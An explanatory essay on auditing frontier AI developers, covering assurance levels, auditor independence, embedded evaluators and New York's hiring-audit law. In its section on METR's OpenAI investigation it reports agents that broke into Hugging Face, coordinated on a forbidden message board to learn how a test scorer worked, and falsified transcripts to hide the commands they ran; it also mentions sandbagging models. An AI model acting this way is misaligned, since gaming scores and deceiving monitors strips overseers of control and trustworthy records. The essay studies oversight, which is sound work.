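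How much an auditor learns from a monitor that raises no alarm depends on how well it detects failures. If a monitor that detects a share s of failures checks n interactions and raises no alarm, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(n × s). For 100,000 interactions, that limit is 3 in 100,000 if the monitor detects every failure and 3 in 10,000 if it detects one in ten. To estimate s, the auditor has to plant known failures among the interactions and count how many the monitor flags.

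## Auditing a company's safety practices

An auditor can monitor only the systems they know about, and a frontier developer usually has many more models than the public can use. Staff may work with unreleased versions that have fewer safeguards and wider access to the company's computers. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend that auditors of frontier developers examine the whole company. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone mistakes a correct finding about one part of a company for a finding about its overall risk.

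An auditor might establish that a company's main chatbot is well controlled but never learn of a riskier model that its engineers use internally. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out a long series of actions. A company with a well-protected public interface may also fail to secure its stored weights, and a thief who takes them can run the model without the public product's filters. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen AI research from at least two frontier developers.

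Testing a model can't show who in the company has the authority to stop a release, whether anyone has ever done so, or what happens after an employee reports an incident. The company's use of computing power is also relevant, because a company that can't account for a large share of it may not fully understand its own activities, or may be hiding a training run.

### From scope to opinion

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adapts the methods of financial auditing to AI. It proposes the "criterion audit", in which an independent outsider uses public, unambiguous pass criteria to determine whether a system meets the requirements of a law or standard. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues describe a similar process for checking whether a whole company follows its own safety framework.

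Suppose a developer promises in its framework to keep its safety case accurate after each release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The auditor first sets the audit's scope, using questionnaires and interviews to find out which models the company has, including internal ones, and which teams are responsible for them. The final report should list anything left out of the audit and explain why, particularly if the company refused access.

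The auditor then needs criteria, and "keep the safety case accurate" is too vague to test. One solution is to translate it into controls, specific measures an auditor can check. Homewood and colleagues give five for this promise, including two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. The company, or a firm it hires, would normally draw up the controls before the audit, which gives the company some influence over its own audit. Under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance on non-financial matters, suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The five controls are easy to understand but may not be complete, because staff could hold every meeting and never correct a false claim in the safety case.

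Next, the company submits documents, and the auditor decides provisionally whether they satisfy each criterion. Organisation charts and board minutes show who is supposed to make decisions, while approval e-mails and incident reports show what people did. The auditor can also run technical tests or check tests the company has already run. Checking existing tests is more efficient if the company has a good internal audit team, but it increases the risk of rubber-stamping. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that such teams review models, the systems around them and the company's governance. Brundage and colleagues think internal teams aren't independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by themselves.

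Interviews can reveal where normal practice differs from the documents. If the release policy lets the head of safety block a launch, the auditor might separately ask the head of safety and several engineers when that last happened. Homewood and colleagues warn that employees may hold back because they fear retaliation, want to protect their pay or worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They suggest anonymous surveys and private interviews, although in a small team a manager could still guess who said what.

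The auditor then tests a random sample of the controls. Suppose the developer released 60 updates in a year and staff skipped the safety meeting after six. An auditor who checks ten updates at random has a 32% chance of missing all six failures. Checking 25 reduces the chance to about 3%. These figures hold only if the auditor chooses the sample from a complete list of updates. For other controls, a live test is better than checking records. For instance, the auditor could stage an incident and time how long staff take to reach someone who can switch the model off.

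Before the auditor finalises the findings, the company should have a chance to correct factual errors. Brundage and colleagues want the company's objections on record, so that readers can see how the auditor dealt with them. They also think an auditor should draw adverse inferences, as financial auditors do, when a company withholds access without a good reason. The auditor then weighs the findings and gives an opinion. One missed meeting may not affect the opinion much, but a release that went ahead despite a block from the head of safety probably should.

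### Limited and reasonable assurance

In other industries, auditors usually give either limited or reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, much of it asking questions and looking for inconsistencies, and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company broke its rules. For reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to make a serious error unlikely, though not impossible, and gives an opinion that the company complied in all material respects.

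An auditor who only read the developer's policy and asked a manager about the safety meetings could give limited assurance at most. One who also checked 25 of the 60 updates would have a much better basis for a positive opinion on that control. Assurance is confidence in the finding, so an auditor could have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier developers:

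| Level | Time | Access and evidence | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Obvious gaps between policies and documents; basic failures of safeguards; no deliberate concealment | The company's statements are largely true |
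| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Grey-box access; samples of training logs; records of computing use and release decisions; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice | The samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any relevant person, record or decision; continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
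| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; surprise inspections; several independent audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is a negative conclusion, like those given for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues accept that some professional standards wouldn't count AAL-1 work as an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor might report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure.

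Brundage and colleagues recommend that every frontier developer start with at least an AAL-1 audit, and that those with the most advanced models move up to AAL-2 soon. In their January 2026 proposal, they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible. With enough investment, they thought, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were uncertain about both dates.

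Some of the necessary tools exist in early form. OpenMined, which develops software for private data analysis, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a system that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's tests. They have tested it only on small models outside commercial use. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts. Hiding the prompts prevents a developer from preparing its model for the test, but it doesn't reveal whether the developer has other models.

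Cost is probably not the main obstacle to AAL-2. Qualified auditors and secure access seem harder to obtain than the money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The heaviest duties under California's SB 53 begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of that.

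A company could still hide a model from its auditor at either of the levels that Brundage and colleagues recommend, so these audits protect the public much better against carelessness than against dishonesty. The four levels are also preliminary, and they rest on judgments about what an auditor could detect, which nobody has yet measured. A company could measure this by planting known problems in its records and seeing which ones the auditor finds, as an auditor would to test a monitor.

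### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A company can have its management of AI certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures a company uses to control its AI work. The company has to assess its risks, make people responsible for them, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certification body first reviews the documents and then checks whether staff follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with shorter checks in between.

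The certificate applies to these procedures, not to a model's behaviour. The standard sets no maximum rate of harmful answers and no level of dangerous ability at which a developer must stop. Suppose one developer accepts a model that gives a harmful answer to 1 in 100 dangerous requests, and another accepts no more than 1 in a million. Both could hold the certificate if they assessed the risk, recorded the decision and followed the rest of their procedures.

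Certification can still be useful, because a company with nobody responsible for incidents is likely to handle them badly. But it covers less than an AAL-2 audit, in which the auditor would also repeat some of the company's safety tests and try to break its safeguards. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes ISO/IEC 42001 as guidance that organisations use mainly for internal management. Outsiders may also see little of the evidence. Homewood and colleagues note that technology companies commonly advertise certificates for standards such as ISO 27001, which covers information security, but show the audit reports only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement.

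### Compliance or acceptable risk

In a compliance review, an auditor checks whether a company follows its safety framework. In an adequacy review, the auditor judges whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to control the risks. Illinois has chosen compliance reviews in SB 315, which will require large frontier developers to have an annual "independent audit of compliance" from January 2028 (law quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that auditors will confirm that companies meet their own standards.

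A company can pass an audit of its safety commitments by promising very little. Google DeepMind's framework, as quoted by Future of Life Institute (2025), aims to ensure that the risk left after safeguards "remains at acceptable levels". It also describes specific steps, such as reviewing the safety case before release. An auditor could check that the review took place, but would have trouble checking that the remaining risk was acceptable. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers make this judgment themselves, based on how they will deploy the model and on the wider risks at the time. The auditor might therefore be able to confirm only that the company considered the risk acceptable.

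Auditors who try to judge the risk directly have no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier systems, according to Brundage and colleagues. If an auditor estimated that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, the estimate would be very uncertain. Even if it were exact, people would disagree about whether the model's benefits justified the risk. An auditor who set the limit on acceptable risk would be making a decision that more properly belongs to a legislature.

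ARI (2026) proposes that the federal government set minimum standards for an adequate safety framework, with independent assurance that companies comply. This would combine the two approaches, because auditors would check compliance with a public standard instead of the company's own commitments. But the government would first have to write the standard, so it would have to resolve the disagreement over acceptable risk that auditors face now.

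Supporters of compliance reviews can reply that outsiders don't know whether companies keep even their existing promises. Homewood and colleagues cite research from other fields that found employees performed better when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they hadn't reported to senior managers. A company that sees its competitors pass credible reviews may also feel less pressure to rush out an untested model.

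Homewood and colleagues acknowledge that reviews of vague commitments could become box-ticking. They propose that reviewers list the commitments they couldn't test, so that the company can make them more specific. For instance, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. If it instead specified when it must consult an expert, an auditor could check whether it did. Outsiders may have to press for such changes, since vague commitments are harder for a company to break.

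There is also a political argument for starting with compliance. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills up to June 2026 and finds that the most demanding bills failed, while more modest bills that followed existing industry practice became law. If legislators wait for agreement on acceptable risk, they may not get any audits.

These are good reasons to start with compliance, as long as auditors publish the list of commitments they couldn't test. If the company publishes only a pass, readers can't tell a demanding framework from an empty one, and may trust the company more than they should. Legislators could also use the list to see where a public standard is most needed.

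### Early trials

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reports a small trial of a general method for examining how an organisation built an AI system and how well the system works. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University produced a chart of who is responsible at each stage of a project, interview questions for each group of people involved, a scale for rating the project against good practice, and a template for the final report. They tried the method on a large company's tool for tagging business documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance.

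The researchers found early evidence that people could use the method in both organisations and that it uncovered problems specific to each system. They also concluded that assessors need flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters. However, they were testing their own method, and on only two systems, and the study doesn't establish that better procedures lead to better results. Neither system was a frontier model, and neither organisation had a strong reason to deceive the assessors, so the trial is also weak evidence of how the method would work against deception.

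METR has tried something closer to an adequacy review. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. The review assessed whether Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly, whether the evidence supported the argument, and whether METR agreed with the conclusion. METR graded each problem as minor, significant or critical, depending on how much it affected that conclusion.

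Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule out dangerous abilities, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%. Anthropic also told employees at the start that the survey would help to rule a higher risk level in or out, and introduced the key question as being about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead employees to understate what the model could do.

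Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to ask what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR pointed out in its original review that one of the five had never directly answered the question. It expected Anthropic to correct this and removed the point from an updated version of the review. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it.

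METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible accounts of the model automating research in a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A reviewer who checked only that Anthropic had carried out a risk assessment could have missed this weakness in the report's evidence.

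The review shows that an auditor can test a company's reasoning without first deciding how much risk society should accept. It began on 6 March 2026, after the model's release, and METR sent its final versions to Anthropic on 27 April. METR saw confidential material, but it received only summaries of Anthropic's follow-up conversations with the five employees. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it allowed METR to disclose that a review was under way. Anthropic did not use the veto or redact anything. METR wants future agreements to let a company redact sensitive information but not block a review.

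## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

The veto Anthropic held over METR's spring review is one of many ways a developer can influence an outside auditor. The developer usually chooses the auditor and pays the fee. It negotiates the questions, decides which records and staff the auditor sees, and often has a say in what the public reads. Afterwards it decides whether to hire the auditor again. An auditor can lose independence at any of these points without anyone acting dishonestly.

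Suppose three auditors each have a 20% chance, independently, of wrongly passing a developer with poor safeguards. If the developer can hire all three privately and publish only the best result, its chance of an undeserved pass rises from 20% to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that would prevent this. According to The Decoder, Anthropic proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators in a June 2026 policy framework.

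An audit's scope can mislead readers even if the auditor is careful. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, and so has an interest in the subject. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes an audit firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The audit firm may also have helped design the controls it tests, in which case it is judging its own work.

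Brundage and colleagues note that developers usually grant auditors access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. An auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to phrase a serious finding gently, and one who hopes for a job at the company has a stronger reason. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and would impose a waiting period on moves between auditing and industry in either direction.

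### Lessons from Enron

Accountants have faced these problems for much longer. Enron, an American energy company, used outside partnerships to keep large debts off its balance sheet and collapsed in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts for years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Andersen's auditors had offices in Enron's building, and several of Enron's senior accountants had come from Andersen. When one of Andersen's accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account.

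Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose the client. The Houston partners who ran the account had much more to lose. A rule based only on an audit firm's total income would have missed the partners' stake in keeping the client.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors hires them instead of the managers. Auditors can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge has to hand the audit to another partner after five years. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them or bar them from auditing listed companies. A levy on listed companies and brokers funds the board, and the federal securities regulator approves its standards and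 budget.

Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Such a body can have its own conflicts of interest. Former employees of the accounting board who had joined the audit firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and KPMG staff revised some paperwork before the inspectors arrived. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million over this and cheating in its internal exams.

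The comparison with accounting is too optimistic in some respects. Andersen had thousands of clients, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an auditor that lost one as a client could lose a large part of its income. The accounting board could also build on agreed accounting rules and a licensed profession.

The biggest difference from financial auditing is that an AI auditor's mistakes may never come to light. A false balance sheet often becomes obvious when the company runs out of cash, as Enron did. But suppose an auditor accepts a developer's estimate that its models carry a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe each year, when the true figure is 1 in 100. Most likely, no catastrophe happens for decades and nobody discovers the error. Auditors of rare risks therefore have much less reason than accountants to fear that mistakes will damage their reputations, so it is more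 important to inspect their work.

### Ways to pay for an audit

Choosing an auditor and paying one are separate decisions, and a reform can change either without the other.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment by the audited company | Company | Company | An auditor can lose the client by reporting bad news |
| Pooled fees | Company or the pool's managers | All developers, through a levy | Shopping continues if the company still chooses |
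| Assignment by a regulator | Regulator | Usually the company | The regulator has to know who is competent |
| Public funding | Government | Taxpayers | Budget cuts and political pressure |
| Insurance | Insurer | Company, through its premium | The insurer has little reason to care about losses above the policy's limit |

Some of the best evidence on these arrangements comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely than auditors under the usual system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit.

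The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. The repeat measurements may have been essential, but AI audits are harder to check this way than chimneys are, because a second auditor may honestly disagree with the first about whether a company's managers take safety seriously.

Insurers have a direct reason to want accurate audits, because they pay if something goes wrong. This is why American fire insurers backed Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses the same amount whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for work on the worst risks. Insurers have also asked to exclude AI risks from their policies, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle those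 requests quickly.

Public funding removes the auditor's financial dependence on the company, and government testers already work this way, but a new administration can change what they look for. For frontier developers, the most promising arrangement seems to be one where companies pay fixed fees into a shared pool and auditors are assigned to them. The auditor's income wouldn't depend on the verdict, and the company couldn't shop around for an auditor. This requires enough competent auditors to assign, and the company would still control the auditor's access, which can matter as much as money.

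### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR doesn't accept payment from developers for independent assessments, so its work at OpenAI in August 2026 helps show how much influence a company can have over assessors it doesn't pay. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour.

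METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the three researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. On the first return visit, they looked into how OpenAI had put together the data. For the second, OpenAI provided a more complete set of transcripts after the researchers had pointed out gaps in a draft. By the end, they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

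The researchers agreed to answer seven questions covering 26 June to 13 July, dates set by OpenAI. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and their compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

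The team couldn't query the main model involved, an internal prototype that OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. So the team could describe what the agents had done but couldn't rerun the episode with different instructions to find out what caused it. The team also didn't have time to read all the transcripts, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. Most of this analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack.

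OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the report to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR was able to state at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted.

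Despite these limits, the team established that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had used a shared message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. It also found that agents had learned how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. They did this in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though only in small trials. OpenAI, which uses transcripts to monitor its agents, let METR publish this uncomfortable finding.

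METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models and needed OpenAI's permission to do the work. METR said that while drafting the report and negotiating redactions, its team was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its judgment calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but its need for future invitations creates a problem similar to a commercial auditor's need for repeat business.

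The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in the period it covered, but it provides no evidence that OpenAI has fixed the problem. METR also didn't check OpenAI's own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which it hadn't seen before publication. The report says that METR and Redwood's work informed OpenAI's analysis, and that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. A reader could easily conclude from this that METR had endorsed the whole report.

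### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as an employee. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed.

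Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) singles out Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Timing is another argument for embedded evaluators. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have usually tested a model shortly before its release, whereas the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the argument holds regardless, because nobody can catch a problem during training by testing only the finished model.

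Krywko reports that Amodei promised the right to publish findings and access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary material, but couldn't remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, objects that evaluators who get a badge and a desk and go to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Andersen's offices inside Enron are a reason to take this concern seriously. Yet Chiodo also argues that auditors need access to people above all, since a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Getting to know a company's staff carries some risk of getting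 to like them. Rotating the evaluators, as accounting firms rotate partners, and having colleagues who never work on site review the findings would both reduce that risk.

Chiodo thinks a company has "already lost the game in terms of safety" if its first proposal includes a right to redact material. Edwards expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical. The category "proprietary" is broad enough that it could cover an embarrassing test result.

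Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has there, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

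Anthropic has since put part of the proposal into practice. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six members and uses company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's conclusions, the change METR had asked for after its spring review.

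The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

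On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

So Anthropic didn't use its redaction rights to suppress disagreement, at least in this case. But METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outside experts would be most useful for interpreting this evidence, but they can't see it. If a regulator received the full report, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for some cases, its experts could check METR's reading of the evidence without revealing that evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

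Anthropic has also brought in commercial evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the company and Accenture, a consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. It acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. By Anthropic's stated criteria, independent evaluators hold no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is hard to judge by these criteria because it helps businesses adopt AI and agreed in December 2025 to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A harsh finding about Claude could hurt that business. Andersen raised the same difficulty when it sold consulting to Enron while auditing its accounts.

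In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei proposed requiring embedded evaluators by law. That would answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke the access. It wouldn't prevent capture, and it would leave open who selects the evaluators unless the law also specified that.

### Auditors without an invitation

Academics and journalists who test a system without asking the company don't need its goodwill, and nobody there edits their reports, but they usually get only black-box access. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators who see more and many independent auditors who see less. The two groups can make up for each other's weaknesses, since embedded evaluators are more likely to learn of an unreleased model and outsiders have less to lose by publishing an embarrassing result about a released one.

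Uninvited auditors face legal risks. An audit may require fake accounts, automated data collection or attempts to get around safeguards, which a company's terms of service may forbid. Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 proposal helped to start algorithm auditing, and Christo Wilson, who later examined pymetrics, were among those who sued the US government in 2016. They feared prosecution under a federal anti-hacking law for using fake accounts to look for discrimination on job sites. In 2020 a federal judge ruled that breaking a website's terms in this way isn't a crime under that law. But other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and a company can still sue for breach of contract or close the researcher's account. In 2021 Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on its platform.

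A safe harbour is a promise of protection for people who meet certain conditions. In 2024 a group of researchers led by Shayne Longpre proposed that AI developers offer two safe harbours, promising not to take legal action against good-faith safety research and not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. The second matters because an automated filter cannot tell a researcher testing whether a chatbot will help with a crime from someone who wants that help.

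Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to adopt safe harbours, but only for researchers who follow established good practice. For example, a researcher might have to avoid collecting users' personal data and report a dangerous flaw to the developer before publishing it. Someone who published working instructions for a weapon would stay liable. Deciding who acted in good faith is difficult. If the developer decides, it can protect friendly researchers and threaten its critics, so an outside body such as a university would be a better judge.

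### Qualified auditors and who accredits them

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise in every role on the development team, because an auditor who doesn't understand a job can't check it. By that standard, an auditor of a frontier developer needs people who understand model training, security, computing infrastructure and management. AI companies compete for most of the same people. Teams of three researchers at OpenAI and six METR employees at Anthropic are very small for companies of this size. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors who lack some of the necessary skills form consortia or subcontract.

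The shortage of auditors also weakens their independence. If only two or three organisations can do an audit, a regulator can't easily exclude one for a conflict of interest, and strict waiting periods would exclude some of the people who know most about frontier models. Money from developers could pay to train more auditors, as Anthropic and Accenture intend, but it would make the new profession dependent on the companies it audits.

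Accreditation would help buyers and readers recognise a competent auditor. In the White House accord of September 2026, AI companies pledged to use independent auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. She thinks the work needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test controls and weigh evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties, so that a firm qualified to check information security couldn't present itself as an expert on biological weapons.

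Brundage and his co-authors propose that the existing evaluation community set up this programme, under the government-approved oversight body. Established evaluators know the work best, but they could write entry rules that keep out competitors. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. California's planned registry of auditors and federal proposals to license verification organisations would give public authorities a more direct role.

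An accreditor could test applicants by giving them a model with a hidden flaw, as in the auditing games, and company records with planted gaps. The pass mark would be hard to set. Even the skilled team that searched for sandbagging models did no better than chance, so a strict test of that skill might fail every applicant.

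## Mandatory audits in operation in New York City and the EU

New York City and the EU both made audits compulsory before there was a profession of accredited auditors. Since July 2023, New York City employers have needed a yearly bias audit for certain hiring software. In late 2024, the largest online platforms in the EU published their first audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA). A New York audit produces a set of impact ratios, while in a DSA audit the auditor gives an opinion on whether a company complies with dozens of legal obligations.

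### What Local Law 144 requires

New York's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for jobs or promotions in the city. Most employers rent these tools, but the vendors have no duties under the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) explains that the city can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere.

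An employer may use a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. For a tool that scores candidates, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. It doesn't have to offer them a human assessment instead, unless another law requires one.

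The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.40 complies if it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

Comparing scores at the median can miss a large gap among the top scorers. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 510 men and 490 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 0.96. If the employer interviews only the 200 top scorers, and 130 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.54, but the law doesn't require anyone to calculate it. For this reason, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring gaps across the whole range of scores.

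The law also takes its list of groups from a yearly federal workforce report. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has voted to stop requiring that report, so the city may have to write its own list.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

Software falls under the law only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of a person. Two employers can therefore use the same tool on similar applicants and have different duties. If an employer says its recruiters give the score no more weight than the interview, it needs no audit, and an outsider can't check whether that is true.

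Wright and colleagues tested how this works for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only to people who apply.

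The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might use one that it considers outside the law, or might be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is true. When the researchers asked employers directly, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

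Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80. There is good reason to suspect that employers publish mainly favourable results, although the small number might mean that the tools are fair. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. People in the audit industry told Wright and colleagues that many tools on the market, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.80. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios for two groups, though it may have stopped using the tool.

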